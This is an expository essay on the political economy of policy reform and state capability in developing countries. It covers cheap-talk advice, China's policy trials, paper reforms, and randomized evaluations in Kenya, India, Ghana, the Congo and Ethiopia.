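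Acemoglu and Robinson's comparison of gold in Australia with diamonds in Sierra Leone shows how leaders can come to keep policies they know to be harmful. When anyone may dig, too many people rush in, and each leaves less for the others. A single company with exclusive rights can plan ahead and recover nearly all of the deposit, so an adviser interested only in efficiency would recommend granting those rights.

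After prospectors found gold in Australia in 1851, the colonial government adopted the inefficient policy of letting anyone dig who paid 30 shillings a month for a licence, and soon half the men in Victoria were working in the goldfields. They resented the fee, which they owed whether or not they found gold, and in 1854 they formed a league that also demanded the vote for all men. Some armed themselves and built a stockade, and about thirty diggers and five policemen died when the police stormed it. The government then cut the fee to a pound a year, and under Victoria's constitution anyone with an annual licence could vote. Eight diggers won seats in the colony's legislature. In 1856 all eight voted for the secret ballot, which passed by 33 votes to 25 and would have tied without them.

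In Sierra Leone, the colonial government gave one company almost exclusive diamond rights in 1935. The company recovered far more of the diamonds than independent diggers did and brought the government more revenue. But no large group of legal miners emerged to demand political rights, and chiefs and other elites led the independence movement. When these leaders gained influence in the 1950s, they taxed the company more and helped it punish illegal diggers. The minister in charge, Siaka Stevens, later ruled the country and used jobs and favours to win support.

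Sierra Leone and Victoria differed in much more than their mining rules. One leader of the Australian league had already campaigned in Britain for the vote, and Britain treated its settlers very differently from its African subjects. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that other forces worked against Sierra Leone, and they call their examples mainly illustrative.

Acemoglu and Robinson's argument would still require advisers to forecast a reform's political effects years ahead, which economists do much less well than estimating the cost of a tariff. Until advisers can make such forecasts, any leader who wants to refuse a reform can say that its political effects are too dangerous. Acemoglu and Robinson limit this problem by being most suspicious of reforms that benefit people who are already powerful.

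### When the winners do not know who they are

Sometimes voters don't know whether they themselves would gain from a reform. Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik show in *Resistance to Reform* (1991) how a majority can then reject a reform that would benefit a majority, even if everyone is rational, nobody minds risk and everybody knows how many people will gain.

In a hypothetical economy of 100 people, 40 work in export industries and 60 in industries that tariffs protect. If the government cut the tariffs, the 40 export workers would gain 0.2 each. Of the other 60 people, 20 would move into exporting and also gain 0.2 each, while the remaining 40 would lose 0.2 each. In total, the 60 winners would gain 12 and the 40 losers would lose 8. If everyone knew in advance how the cut would affect them, it would pass by 60 votes to 40.

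But nobody in the protected industries knows which 20 of them will gain. Each of the 60 has a one in three chance of gaining 0.2 and a two in three chance of losing 0.2, for an expected loss of about 0.067. All 60 vote against the reform, and it fails.

The winners could offer to compensate the losers, since the gains of 12 exceed the losses of 8. But the reform would reveal who had won, and the 60 winners would then be a majority with no reason to keep paying. People in the protected industries can foresee this, so they put little trust in the promise.

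Uncertainty can also help a bad reform pass. In Fernandez and Rodrik's second example, 90 of 100 people are in the declining industries. Of these, 20 would gain 0.3 and 70 would lose 0.067, so each expects a small gain of 0.015 and votes yes. Afterwards the 70 losers know who they are and can repeal the reform. Voters who mistakenly reject a reform get no such chance to correct their error, because they never learn who would have won. Uncertainty therefore favours the existing policy on balance. Antonio Ciccone pointed out in a 2004 comment on *Resistance to Reform* that reforms may last longer than this implies. People move into the activities that a reform rewards and then vote to keep it, including some who would have voted against it if they had known everything in advance.

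Fernandez and Rodrik were trying to explain why business in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey opposed trade liberalisation when authoritarian governments introduced it, and later became its strongest defender. This pattern fits their model, but liberalisation succeeded in all four countries, so these cases cannot show how often uncertainty blocks it.

If they are right, some political obstacles are gaps in information, and better analysis could remove them. In the first example, the reform needs 11 more votes, so it would pass if 11 people in the protected industries learned that they were more likely than not to gain, even if a forecaster could not identify all 20 future winners. Forecasting this for particular workers and firms is demanding, and it differs from the usual advice about the total gain, which everybody in the example already knows. With a good forecast, the losers would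 also know for certain that they will lose, and they might fight harder than people who still have some hope.

### Why ministers discount what advisers tell them

A forecast only helps if people believe it, and they have reason to doubt one from somebody who wants the reform to pass. Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that senders lose nothing by sending and listeners cannot check. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) analyses cheap talk between a well-informed sender and a receiver who makes the decision. If their aims differ somewhat, the sender can convey only a range in which the truth lies.

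Alexander Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024), from a class he taught at MIT, has an example that is easier to follow as a budget decision. Suppose the right budget for a programme is 0, 25, 50 or 75 million dollars. The minister wants to spend the right amount, and the adviser, who knows what it is, always wants to spend 18.75 million more. If the right amount is 0 and the minister believes every report, an honest report leaves spending 18.75 million below what the adviser wants, while a report of 25 million leaves it only 6.25 million above. The adviser will therefore exaggerate, and a minister who understands this cannot take the reports at face value.

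If the four figures are equally likely, the minister can still believe the adviser about whether the programme deserves any money. When it deserves none, the adviser would rather the minister spend nothing than the 50 million that would follow a favourable report, which is too much even for the adviser. But after a favourable report the minister spends 50 million whether the right figure is 25, 50 or 75 million.

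Advice becomes more precise as the adviser's and the minister's aims get closer. In the standard version of the model, the right figure is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. An adviser who wants a figure 10 points higher than the minister does can convey at most two different messages, while one who wants a figure 1 point higher can convey up to seven.

The same problem appears in the model of the leader's choice. Suppose α is 0.2 and the leader meets an adviser who cares only about the public. A reform worth 20 to the public scores 4, so the leader keeps the present policy, which scores 5. A reform worth 30 would score 6, and the leader would adopt it. The adviser is tempted to say 30 when the true value is 20. The leader knows this and may dismiss the figure even when the reform is worth 30, so honest advisers lose influence too.

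Ministers in poor countries have reason to suspect their advisers' motives. Lenders want to lend, aid agencies have programmes to promote and consultants hope for the next contract. This may partly explain why the policymakers in the experiments on development programmes gave so much weight to local experts. Better analysis does little to reduce the suspicion, since a minister who distrusts an adviser will discount even an excellent forecast. Asking several advisers with different interests can help, as Wolitzky explains, and ministers don't have to take evidence on trust if their own staff can check it.

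### Reforms a leader can survive

Rodrik agrees that powerful interests matter, but he doubts that leaders always know what serves theirs. If powerful people only want a larger income, it is odd that they keep the economy poor, since a reform that enlarges it creates enough to make them better off too. The usual answers are that nobody can credibly promise to compensate them, or that growth would cost them their power. Rodrik replies that both answers assume leaders have only a few fixed options, when leaders and their advisers can invent new ones, much as engineers invent new machines.

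He illustrates this with a curve he calls the political transformation frontier. It shows the most a ruler can take at each level of income for everyone else, allowing for the effect on the ruler's hold on power. The curve rises at first because a ruler can take more from a richer population. Past a certain point it falls because richer citizens become able to replace the ruler. The ruler therefore keeps everyone else's income at the level where the curve peaks, although the economy could produce far more. A good political idea moves the curve outwards, so that everyone can have more without the ruler losing power.

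China's farm reforms gave farmers a reason to grow more without hurting the groups that benefited from the old policy. In the 1970s farmers had to deliver grain to the state at low prices, which gave the state revenue and city workers cheap food. Freeing prices would have hurt both. From the late 1970s the government instead kept the compulsory deliveries and let farmers sell anything beyond them at market prices. Suppose a village owes 100 sacks at 10 yuan each and the market price is 20 yuan. It still gives up 1,000 yuan on those sacks, but it earns 20 yuan on every extra one, so it has good reason to grow more. City workers keep their cheap food and the state keeps its revenue.

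In the model of the leader's choice, a reform designed like this also gives the leader a private benefit. Suppose that benefit is 3. A leader who believes the reform brings the public only 10 now chooses it if α is above 0.2, and one who learns the true figure of 20 chooses it if α is above 0.1. With the original reform, perfect information lowered the threshold only to 0.25. Redesigning the reform therefore wins over more leaders than explaining it does, and a reform that gives the leader 5 or more would attract even one who cares nothing for the public.

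Rodrik offers this as a direct reply to Acemoglu and Robinson, who he thinks are too pessimistic because they take interests largely as given. Ghana illustrates their disagreement. A more inventive adviser might have found a way for Busia to devalue while protecting urban food prices for a few years, but nobody can know whether the army would have accepted it.

It is hard to test how much ideas matter on their own. Rodrik points out that China's leaders refused to consider such reforms until Mao died, and says that their ideas changed, not the structure of power. But the death of a dictator changes who holds power, at least at the top. In Rodrik's other cases, including Japan's industrialisation after 1868 and South Africa's move to democracy, somebody also found a workable solution. Countries where clever people looked for one and failed are much less likely to appear in such a list. He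 also accepts that new political ideas can help rulers at everyone else's expense.

His account does suggest that the ideas are more likely to come from people in the country than from outside advisers. The Chinese planners got the idea for the two-price system by noticing that farmers were already selling grain illegally, which made the farmers richer at no cost to the state. An outside economist might not have known about those sales, and the farmers would have been unlikely to tell one.

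### What China's government learned from its own trials

Even a leader who wants to learn what works depends on officials with interests of their own. Few governments can match the scale on which China has tested policies in selected places before deciding whether to adopt them nationally. In *Policy Experimentation in China* (2021), Shaoda Wang and David Yang used 19,812 government documents to trace 633 such experiments between 1980 and 2020. About 46% of the completed experiments never became national policy.

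The planning commission that oversees many of the experiments says that test sites should be fairly representative, but in about 81% of the experiments they were richer on average than the places left out. Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of this bias toward richer places to officials' careers and connections. Local leaders who took part in a successful experiment were 22% more likely to win promotion, while taking part in a failed one brought no advantage. Places whose leaders had more to gain from promotion joined more experiments. When a ministry got a new minister who had once worked in a province, it assigned that province 29% more of its experiments. The central government also avoided places with recent unrest.

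Local officials worked unusually hard to make the trials succeed. During an experiment, counties spent about 5% more than usual on the policy area being tested, and leaders with stronger hopes of promotion spent even more. When the same policies went national, other counties did not raise their spending. The trial results therefore partly reflected the extra money and the ambition of the officials in charge.

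The central government did not fully allow for this. Wang and Yang examined luck unrelated to a policy's quality, such as a sudden rise in a county's income from land. When such a windfall doubled a test county's land revenue, the policy became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. When a change of local leader happened to bring in someone one standard deviation more ambitious, the likelihood rose by 7.1 percentage points. The average effect of policies on growth was also 74% smaller once they spread than at the test sites. If a trial seemed to add 2 points to growth, officials should have expected about half a point elsewhere.

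The bias also tended to favour richer regions, because most test sites were rich and places similar to the test sites gained more from the national policies. One reform, which gave counties more control over their finances, started in better-off places. It helped richer counties and hurt poorer ones, and Wang and Yang estimate that extending it nationwide would have had no net effect. In this case the government kept testing for more than a decade, reached the poorer counties and did not adopt the reform nationally.

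Wang and Yang did not try to measure whether China would have done better without experiments. In the final version of their article (2025), they still credit China's institutions with making experiments possible on such a scale. With Kaicheng Luo, they have since estimated in *Laboratories of Autocracy* (2025) that the economic costs of centralising policymaking in China have been much larger than the benefits.

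Good analysts could correct part of the distortion. The incomes of the test sites are public, and a statistician can adjust for them or insist on choosing sites by lottery. The extra money and effort are harder to correct for, because the officials who report the results gain when a trial looks successful.

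## Reforms adopted on paper and not carried out

Officials in China's test counties worked hard on the policies they were trying out, at least during the trial. In many low-capacity states, by contrast, a government can pass a reform, win praise for it abroad and find years later that its officials work as they did before. A paper reform is a change in laws, forms or organisation charts that leaves the work itself unchanged. Academics call this isomorphic mimicry, a term from the sociology of organisations.

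### Good laws and ordinary practice

After its civil war, Mozambique rewrote its public finance laws and installed a modern computer system to move government money. It scored higher than every African country except South Africa and Mauritius on the common indicators donors use to assess such systems. But Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012) point out in *Looking Like a State* that Mozambique averaged a B on the indicators describing laws and procedures and a C on those describing what officials do. The budget documents were exemplary, but it was much harder to see how ministries spent the money, because internal controls were weak and the powerful state companies reported little about their spending.

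The reform had some effect, since money moved through the new system more efficiently than before. But nobody had asked ministry officials what kind of system they needed, and they complained that this one required management skills they did not have.

In the Solomon Islands, which was recovering from violence in the early 2000s, a large foreign mission built a courthouse and a jail for millions of dollars. The court sat twice in the building's first year, and the jail held a handful of inmates. There were 800 cases waiting, magistrates seldom visited, and officials were paid only when there was money.

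In 1996 researchers visiting rural schools in several Indian states found 48% of teachers absent. In 2001 the central government began a national programme that paid for more teachers, training and better buildings. It delivered much of what it had promised to fund, enrolment rose, and many schools looked better. But when the researchers returned in 2008, their preliminary figure for teacher absence was again 48%, and a separate national survey found no systematic gain in basic reading and arithmetic.

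### Why the forms spread

Pritchett and colleagues explain reforms that are adopted but not carried out by how public organisations gain legitimacy. A ministry can earn support by delivering something people value or by resembling ministries that work elsewhere. Delivering better schools takes years and depends on thousands of teachers, while a new education law modelled on a respected country's takes months, and a foreign expert can certify it as best practice. If the people who supply money and approval cannot tell the two kinds of ministry apart, or don't try to, copying is the sensible choice for the minister.

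Donors give governments more reason to adopt reforms they don't carry out. An aid agency has to show each year what it has achieved, and it can easily count training sessions, new laws and reforms under way. Matt Andrews argued in *The Limits of Institutional Reform in Development* (2013) that governments often adopt such reforms as signals, to win outside support. Nobody has to be dishonest for this to happen. A reformer in the finance ministry may sincerely believe that a new budget law will change behaviour, since countries with good budgets have laws like it.

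Capable countries have very different laws, so an adviser who copies "the" system they use is usually copying one of several. The Netherlands gets good school results by paying for pupils to attend whichever school they choose, while most rich countries run their schools through a large ministry. Japan and Britain organised relations between banks and the state quite differently.

When a copied reform disappoints, the usual responses keep the cycle of failed reform going. The government may look for a better policy, but if the new one is as hard for the same staff to carry out, it will fail too. It may train the staff, which helps little if they already know what to do and have no reason to do it. A donor may protect its own project by setting up a separate, better-paid unit, and the project then succeeds while the ministry stays as it was. Or the government and donors may see that the programme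 works in Denmark and conclude that it needs more money.

More advice encourages the first of these responses. AI systems can now draft an excellent law in an afternoon, which makes drafting, already the easiest part of a reform, even easier.

There is still a case for passing the law, because journalists and judges can hold officials to it, and some laws take effect in practice only years later. Pritchett and colleagues also accept that some solutions work across countries. No country needs to invent its own vaccines or its own cure for hyperinflation. They object to copying in fields such as justice, schooling and public administration, where results depend on many face-to-face decisions by unsupervised staff.

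### What overload does to a weak organisation

A copied reform may also do harm. *Capability Traps?* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2010) calls this premature load bearing. Reformers ask an organisation to do more than it can, and the strain weakens it or makes it collapse.

An imaginary labour inspector visits thirty factories a year and does it reasonably well. The government then adopts a modern labour code that covers four hundred factories and requires a forty-page report on each. The inspector can't comply, so he chooses which factories to visit, and that choice is worth money to the owners. His supervisor can't discipline him for missing inspections, because every inspector misses most of them. After a few years the staff assume the rules are not meant literally, and even the thirty honest inspections may stop. This is harder to undo than to prevent. Pritchett and colleagues argue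 that once officials live on what they can extract, politicians come to depend on a share of it, and few people with any influence want the reform.

The argument that overload can make an organisation worse, instead of merely failing to improve it, is plausible, but it rests on individual cases, and how often this happens is unclear. It implies that the right recommendation may be a shorter law that covers the thirty factories, but Pritchett and colleagues note that professionals find it unattractive to scale a policy down to what a government can deliver.

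### How long capability takes to build

*Looking Like a State* includes some startling estimates of how slowly capability grows. For three international ratings, the calculation puts each country on a scale where Somalia scores 1 and Singapore 10. It assumes that a country had no capability at independence, spreads its progress evenly over the years since, and asks when it would reach Singapore at that pace. If *s* is the score in 2008 and *T* the number of years since independence, then

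years still needed = *T* × (10 − *s*) / (*s* − 1).

Myanmar became independent in 1948 and scored 2.5 for government effectiveness. It had gained 1.5 points in sixty years, so at that rate it would need another 300 years to close the remaining gap of 7.5 points. The other two ratings measure how efficiently a government uses its resources and how far public services have deteriorated.

| Country | Effectiveness | Use of resources | Public services | Average (years) |
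|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 112 | 104 | 153 | 123 |
| Sierra Leone | 124 | 134 | 282 | 180 |
| Myanmar | 302 | 750 | 500 | 517 |
| Afghanistan | 834 | 1,501 | 1,931 | 1,422 |
| Haiti | 640 | 583 | 4,080 | 1,768 |

The fifteen weakest countries would need 672 years on average, and the next fifteen 209.

The method assumes zero capability at independence, which makes past progress look as fast as it could have been and so favors shorter waits. But the estimates are sensitive to small changes in a country's score. Myanmar would need 210 years if its true score were 3 instead of 2.5, and 480 years if it were 2. The date of independence also matters. Haiti has one of the longest waits partly because it won its independence in 1804, so the formula spreads its progress over two centuries.

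Pritchett and colleagues also examined recent change using a different rating, with yearly scores from 1985 to 2009. The median country had not improved in either the quality of its bureaucracy or its control of corruption. Most of the thirty countries with the weakest bureaucracies had got worse, so at their own pace they would never get there. At the average country's pace, they would need about 300 to 500 years. Yet Myanmar, at its own recent pace, would get there in 72 years.

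These dates are not reliable enough to plan around, partly because a straight line leaves out the possibility that a country speeds up, as South Korea did. The estimates do support the claim that few weak states have improved quickly, despite decades of effort and billions of dollars of aid. An adviser to most of these states should probably expect to work with roughly the existing administration over the five to ten years of Amodei's forecast.

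### School improvement plans in Madhya Pradesh

A programme in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh gave schools what looked very much like good advice. Muralidharan and Singh (2020), in *Improving Public Sector Management at Scale?*, evaluated it in 1,774 schools that they had chosen by lottery. The programme assessed each school comprehensively, gave it detailed ratings and drew up an improvement plan specific to that school, all of which are international best practice. It did not change what happened to staff who ignored the plan.

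Almost every school completed its assessment, and the ratings were informative, so the advice was not based on bad data. But the programme had no effect on how the schools functioned or what pupils learned. In interviews, front-line officials said its main result was extra reporting and paperwork.

Governments still judged the programme a success and extended it to more than 600,000 schools across India. Administrators could see that schools were completing assessments and filing plans, but they could tell that nothing else was happening only by comparing them with schools outside the programme. Muralidharan and Singh compared matched schools in Madhya Pradesh and found that pupils in the expanded programme were still learning no more than before.

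The trial is hard to reconcile with the idea that schools mainly lack information. A defender of advice could argue that head teachers may have already known their school's faults, or that the plans asked for things beyond their control, but either explanation would mean that the obstacle was something other than ignorance.

### One contract and two employers in Kenya

The role of the administration itself can be seen more closely in Kenya, where two organisations carried out an identical policy at the same time. Earlier trials in western Kenya and in India had found that children learn more when schools hire extra teachers on short contracts, renewed only if the teacher does well. Such teachers cost far less than civil servants, who earned an average of $261 a month in the Kenyan schools studied in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues,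 2018).

In 2009 the government announced that it would fund contract teachers, and the researchers built a trial into the pilot. The trial covered 192 crowded government primary schools in all eight provinces. A lottery let 64 schools hire a teacher under the Ministry of Education and another 64 hire one under the charity World Vision. The other 64 got no extra teacher. Both programs used the same contracts and ran from June 2010 to October 2011.

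After adjusting for each school's scores before the trial, pupils in the World Vision schools scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than pupils in schools without a contract teacher. Pupils in the ministry's schools scored 0.02 higher, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The contrast depends heavily on the adjustment for starting scores. Without it, the gains are 0.15 and 0.12, and the two employers look about equally good. The ministry's schools happened to start with higher scores, so the same final result meant less progress. Adjusting for a chance difference like this is standard practice, and the researchers found no sign that anyone had interfered with the lottery. Still, the adjusted gap of 0.16 has a plausible range from about zero to 0.35, so the evidence that the ministry did worse is only fairly good.

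The ministry's schools and World Vision's looked alike on anything an inspector might check. In the ministry's group, 88% of schools hired a teacher, compared with 86% in World Vision's, and nearly all the teachers taught the right grade at least some of the time. The ministry's recruits also had more schooling. The groups differed in the routine work after hiring. Ministry teachers waited an average of three months for late pay, compared with two months for World Vision's, and fewer of their schools received a monitoring visit. Schools where pay came later made smaller gains. Bold and colleagues calculate that one extra month of delay would be associated with about a third of the gap in gains between the two employers.

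National politics probably mattered more. In October 2010, four months into the pilot, political pressure from outside the ministry led the government to hire 18,000 contract teachers nationwide without waiting for the results. The teachers' union sued and went on strike, and in September 2011 the government agreed to make all 18,000 permanent civil servants.

The trial's own teachers had no part in that deal, but 38% of those employed by the ministry believed that the union represented their interests, compared with 15% of those employed by World Vision. Teachers who expect a permanent post anyway have less reason to work to get a contract renewed. In the ministry's schools, gains were almost 0.3 standard deviations lower where the teacher had been in contact with the union, with no such difference in the World Vision schools. Bold and colleagues attribute roughly half of the gap between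 the employers to this backlash. The estimate is tentative because contact with the union was not randomly assigned.

Small pilots don't face this kind of opposition because they threaten nobody. An adviser who recommends a policy based on a charity's trial is therefore guessing whether the government's staff can run it and who will oppose it once it is large enough to notice, since the trial tested neither.

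The ministry might have succeeded with the right design. The researchers also varied the pay, who did the hiring, and whether the parents and staff on the school's management committee were trained to oversee the teacher. With higher pay, trained committees and hiring by district officials, the ministry's schools gained 0.53 standard deviations. World Vision's best version used the same pay and training but left hiring to the schools, and gained about 0.8. That version gained only about 0.1 under the ministry. Each of these groups had just four schools, so the exact figures are unreliable, but they suggest that the best design depends on who runs it, and that copying the charity's best version would have been poor advice for the ministry. In the national expansion, the government dropped the committee training, which had been part of the best version under both employers.

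### Half-built schools in Ghana

The failures of Ghana's local governments are easier to see than those in the Kenyan and Indian cases. In *Bricks-and-mortar institutions matter*, Williams (2015) assembled a database of more than 14,000 infrastructure projects that district governments undertook from 2011 to 2013. Most were small, such as schools and latrines, and districts either finished them promptly or not at all. In *The Political Economy of Unfinished Development Projects*, Williams (2017) estimates that a third of the projects that are started are never completed, and that these use up nearly a fifth of all local government investment.

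On most of the unfinished projects, the contractor had done more work than the government had paid for, Williams writes in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Unfinished development projects in Ghana*. This doesn't fit the common assumption that the cause is corruption, with contractors paying a bribe, collecting the money and leaving. Williams also tested whether politicians were steering completed projects to their supporters, and did not find that they were.

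His own explanation is that local politicians cannot bind themselves to a shared plan. For example, three councillors might each want a school in their own area when the budget pays for one school a year. Building one at a time would give all three areas a school after three years, but the councillor whose turn comes last has to trust the others to keep the bargain once their own schools are open. So each insists on starting immediately, and the district spends the first year's money on walls for all three schools. The next year, two of the councillors would rather fund a clinic and a market in their own areas than put a roof on someone else's school. All three would have been better off building one school at a time, but none of them could credibly promise to stick to that plan.

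The evidence fits Williams's explanation and not the rival ones, though it cannot show what happened in each council's meetings. Neither a new anti-corruption agency nor better data on which villages need schools would help finish these buildings. Williams finds that the rules governing a district's funds can raise completion rates. His explanation suggests a remedy such as requiring districts to finish old projects before starting new ones, which their staff are able to do. A good diagnosis is valuable here because the popular one leads governments to spend effort on the wrong problem.

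### A lower tax rate for a weaker tax office

A state's capability can also change which policy is best, even when everyone agrees on the aim. In *The State Capacity Ceiling on Tax Rates*, Augustin Bergeron, Gabriel Tourek and Jonathan Weigel (2024) showed this for property tax in Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of the Congo where very few owners pay the tax. Working with the provincial government, they randomly assigned 38,028 property owners to the usual rate or to a cut of 17%, 33% or 50%.

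Leaving aside the cost of collection, revenue is the rate times the share of owners who pay:

revenue = *t* × *p*(*t*).

Raising a tax rate brings in more from each person who pays but reduces the number who do. Revenue is highest at the rate where a further 1% increase would drive away 1% of payers. In Kananga, compliance rose so much when the rate fell that the existing rate was above that level, and cutting it by about a third would have raised the most revenue.

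The researchers then examined the effect of stronger enforcement. A lottery had again decided which owners received a letter warning about enforcement, and collectors had been randomly assigned to neighbourhoods, so some neighbourhoods had more effective collectors. Adding the warning to every letter, or replacing the weakest quarter of collectors with average ones, would raise the revenue-maximising rate by about 40%.

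The numbers in the next table are invented, but they roughly follow the pattern of these results. The old tax rate counts as 100. In the weak office, the share of owners who pay is 24% minus 0.18 percentage points for every point of the rate. In the stronger office, a high rate deters owners less, and the share falls by only 0.13 percentage points for every point. The table gives revenue per 100 owners, measured in tax bills at the old rate.

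| Rate, as a share of the old one | Weak office: share who pay | Weak office: revenue | Stronger office: share who pay | Stronger office: revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6% | 6.0 | 11% | 11.0 |
| 83% | 9% | 7.5 | 13% | 11.0 |
| 67% | 12% | 8.0 | 15% | 10.2 |
| 50% | 15% | 7.5 | 18% | 8.8 |

Cutting the tax rate by a third raises the weak office's revenue by a third and lowers the stronger one's by about 7%. An adviser who took the stronger office's rate to the weak one would be recommending a policy that works in one place but not in the other. Better enforcement raises revenue more than either change of rate, nearly doubling it at the old rate, but it may take years, while a government can change a rate at once.

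This is a favourable case for advice, because the best tax rate under weak enforcement is not obvious and a good analyst can work it out. Most finance ministries would instinctively try to raise more by charging more. But the analyst needs to know how many people pay at different rates, and the province learned that only by charging thousands of owners different amounts. Nobody could have worked it out from other countries' published tax codes. It is also unclear whether owners would keep paying at a lower rate year after year or come to expect another discount.

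### Starting from the problem

*Escaping Capability Traps through Problem-Driven Iterative Adaptation (PDIA)* (Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, 2012) proposes a way for weak organisations to find policies that suit them. Reformers begin with a problem that local people want solved rather than a solution from abroad. Senior people let their staff depart from the usual procedure, try small changes, see quickly what happens, and adjust. Many people across the organisation take part, because a single champion at the top cannot make a reform last.

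For late salaries in Kenya, the method would start with the three-month delay in teachers' pay rather than with a new payroll system. A team of district and ministry officials would follow one payment from office to office until they found where it stops. They might try a fix in two districts, check the next month's payments, and change the fix if the money was still late. If the cause was a missing signature, the fix might cost nothing. An outside adviser is useful here mostly for asking questions and knowing what other places have tried.

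The evidence for the method is weaker than the evidence against reforms adopted only on paper. It consists largely of case studies, often written by the method's advocates, such as Andrews and Samji's account of two workshops in Mozambique. Departments that volunteer are probably more willing to change than others, and with no comparison group, nobody can say how they would have done without the method.

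The approach also needs someone in authority to protect officials who break with procedure, and there may be no such person where leaders profit from the way things are. Officials can use the freedom to experiment to steal, especially in an agency that already sells exemptions. Officials who judge their own experiments also have reasons to report success, as they did in China, even though its central government is far better able to check up on them than the governments of most poor countries are.

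Scale is a further difficulty, which Pritchett and colleagues themselves raised against an older tradition of small local projects. They admire Grameen Bank, which lends to poor people in Bangladesh, but observe that it has not changed the country's financial system. A hundred teams that each fix a hundred local problems might also leave the ministry above them unchanged. The method Pritchett and colleagues propose also takes patience, but aid agencies work with fixed budgets and plans agreed in advance.

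Donors might achieve some of the same goals by changing what they pay for. Under Cash on Delivery aid, proposed by Nancy Birdsall and William Savedoff, a donor and a government agree on a result, such as the number of children who finish primary school, and the donor pays for each one that an independent checker confirms. The government chooses its own methods and is paid nothing for a law that changes no behaviour. The approach requires a countable result, so it suits schooling and vaccination better than courts or bank regulation. Aid agencies may also be reluctant to try it. Pritchett and colleagues find that they would rather pay for recognised best practice than risk appearing to have backed a failure.

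## Information and monitoring inside the administration

A ministry that wants to find out why salaries arrive late, or a donor that wants to pay for results, needs to know what is happening in schools, clinics and local offices. Officials who run programmes are often badly wrong about this. Several governments have let researchers test whether better information changes what those officials do.

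### How well officials know their districts

In *Hierarchy and Information*, Rogger and Somani (2018) compared Ethiopian officials' estimates of basic facts about the districts they served with the census and the government's own records. In 2016 interviewers questioned 1,831 officials from 382 federal, regional and district organisations, without letting them look anything up. Every official estimated a district's population, and those who worked in education also estimated figures such as the number of children in primary school.

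Only 22% of officials' estimates of district population came within 20% of the census figure. Across all the facts about districts, 49% of officials were off by at least half of the recorded figure, and education officials were off by 76% on average when estimating primary enrolment. Federal officials answered about the region they said they knew best, and regional officials about their own, yet only 18% correctly ranked a small, a medium and a large district there by population. Random guessing would succeed about 17% of the time. If these officials had allocated money using their own population estimates, a quarter of the districts would have received at least 30% too much.

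The typical official thought that the office in charge of the statistics would supply the right figures within a day. But only 13% named a computerised information system as their main source, and most relied on field visits, reports from front-line staff and conversations with colleagues.

Rogger and Somani think officials didn't seek out information because they had little to gain from it. An official whose boss can overrule every decision has little reason to learn the facts. In Ethiopia, the central government cannot overrule a district's day-to-day decisions, and district officials' errors were 0.33 standard deviations smaller than those of central officials asked about the same places. Within an office, managers knew no more than their staff. District officials had no advantage in the offices that monitored their own performance least. These comparisons are not randomized, and district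 officials also had an easier task because they had only one district to remember.

The researchers used a lottery to test the effect of sending officials the figures. About two weeks before the interviews, the government sent some organisations a circular with the official data, in the usual format and through the usual channels. Errors in those organisations were 0.28 standard deviations smaller after statistical adjustments, but the raw comparison shows no improvement. Some adjustment is necessary because every regional office received the data and central officials make larger errors to begin with, but other reasonable adjustments give an effect only about half as large.

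The circular helped most in the worst-managed organisations and made no detectable difference in the best-managed 40%, probably because officials there already knew the figures. This is encouraging for the use of cheap information in weak administrations, but Rogger and Somani did not find that districts whose officials made smaller errors had better services. The circular changed what officials believed, as the evidence session did for Brazil's mayors, but that may not improve schools or clinics.

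### Figures that bring in money

Rogger and Somani had to assume the government's records were correct. Sandefur and Glassman (2015), in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, compared such records with independent household surveys in several African countries and found that the official figures systematically exaggerated progress. They give two explanations, both financial.

Governments sometimes mislead donors. One aid programme rewarded countries for the vaccination rates they reported. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, estimates that this led 41 African countries to overstate by 5% how many children had received the full course of vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough.

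Schools also mislead their own governments. Official enrolment figures diverged from the survey estimates after governments replaced school fees with a grant for each pupil. A head teacher with 400 pupils could, for example, report 460 and collect 60 extra grants. If every school inflated its figures by the same proportion, the ministry would see enrolment rise by 15% with no more children in class. A human or AI adviser who relies on these figures may use excellent methods and still recommend building schools in the wrong places.

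Household surveys are more accurate, but they often don't provide the information a ministry needs. A survey of a few thousand families can be used to estimate national enrolment but not to identify which district needs teachers. Independent checks, as in Cash on Delivery aid, reduce the temptation to invent results. Another solution is to use information that the people being monitored don't record themselves, such as the time a computer logged a payment or what the intended recipients report by phone.

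### Finding the late wages

India's rural employment scheme offers households up to 100 days of paid manual work a year, and more than 50 million households take part. Local officials are supposed to process wages within eight days of each spell of work, but in the states of Madhya Pradesh and Jharkhand they were taking 18 days on average.

A government website already showed where each payment was stuck, but a typical subdistrict officer, responsible for 45 village areas with five processing steps each, had to open about 225 pages to see all the delays. In *Can Reducing Information Frictions Strengthen State Capacity*, Dodge, Neggers and colleagues (2025) describe PayDash, an app they built with the Ministry of Rural Development. It put the delays on one screen without collecting any new data, showed which official was responsible for each, and let the user phone or message that official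 with a tap. It also worked offline.

The researchers wanted to know why wages were late as well as whether the PayDash app helped. If subdistrict officers were delaying wages on purpose, for instance to extract bribes, giving them better information about the delays would achieve nothing, and only their supervisors in the district office could use the app to fix the problem. But if the officers were simply overworked, the app should help whoever received it, since a supervisor could pass on the information. The researchers therefore randomly assigned 73 districts to four groups. In 17 only the district supervisors got PayDash, in 16 only the subdistrict officers, in 20 both, and in 20 neither.

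Payments sped up by about the same amount in all three groups that had the app, including the one in which both levels had it. Gains were larger where officers had heavier workloads, and independent audits found no change in the misuse of money. These findings fit overwork much better than deliberate delay. But some groups had fewer than 20 districts, so the study could have missed a moderate difference between groups.

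The estimated gain has shrunk as the researchers revised their analysis, from 24% faster processing in the February 2025 draft to 17% in a later version, *From Delay to PayDay*. In the latest figures, from VoxDev's *Overburdened bureaucrats, not corruption, are delaying public benefits in India* (2026), processing time fell by 1.4 days, or 16%, and the share of payments that missed the legal deadline fell by 9 percentage points. Officials also provided 9% more work, mostly in the season when farms offer little. Supervisors with PayDash transferred fewer subordinates, possibly because they could see when a delay was not the officer's fault.

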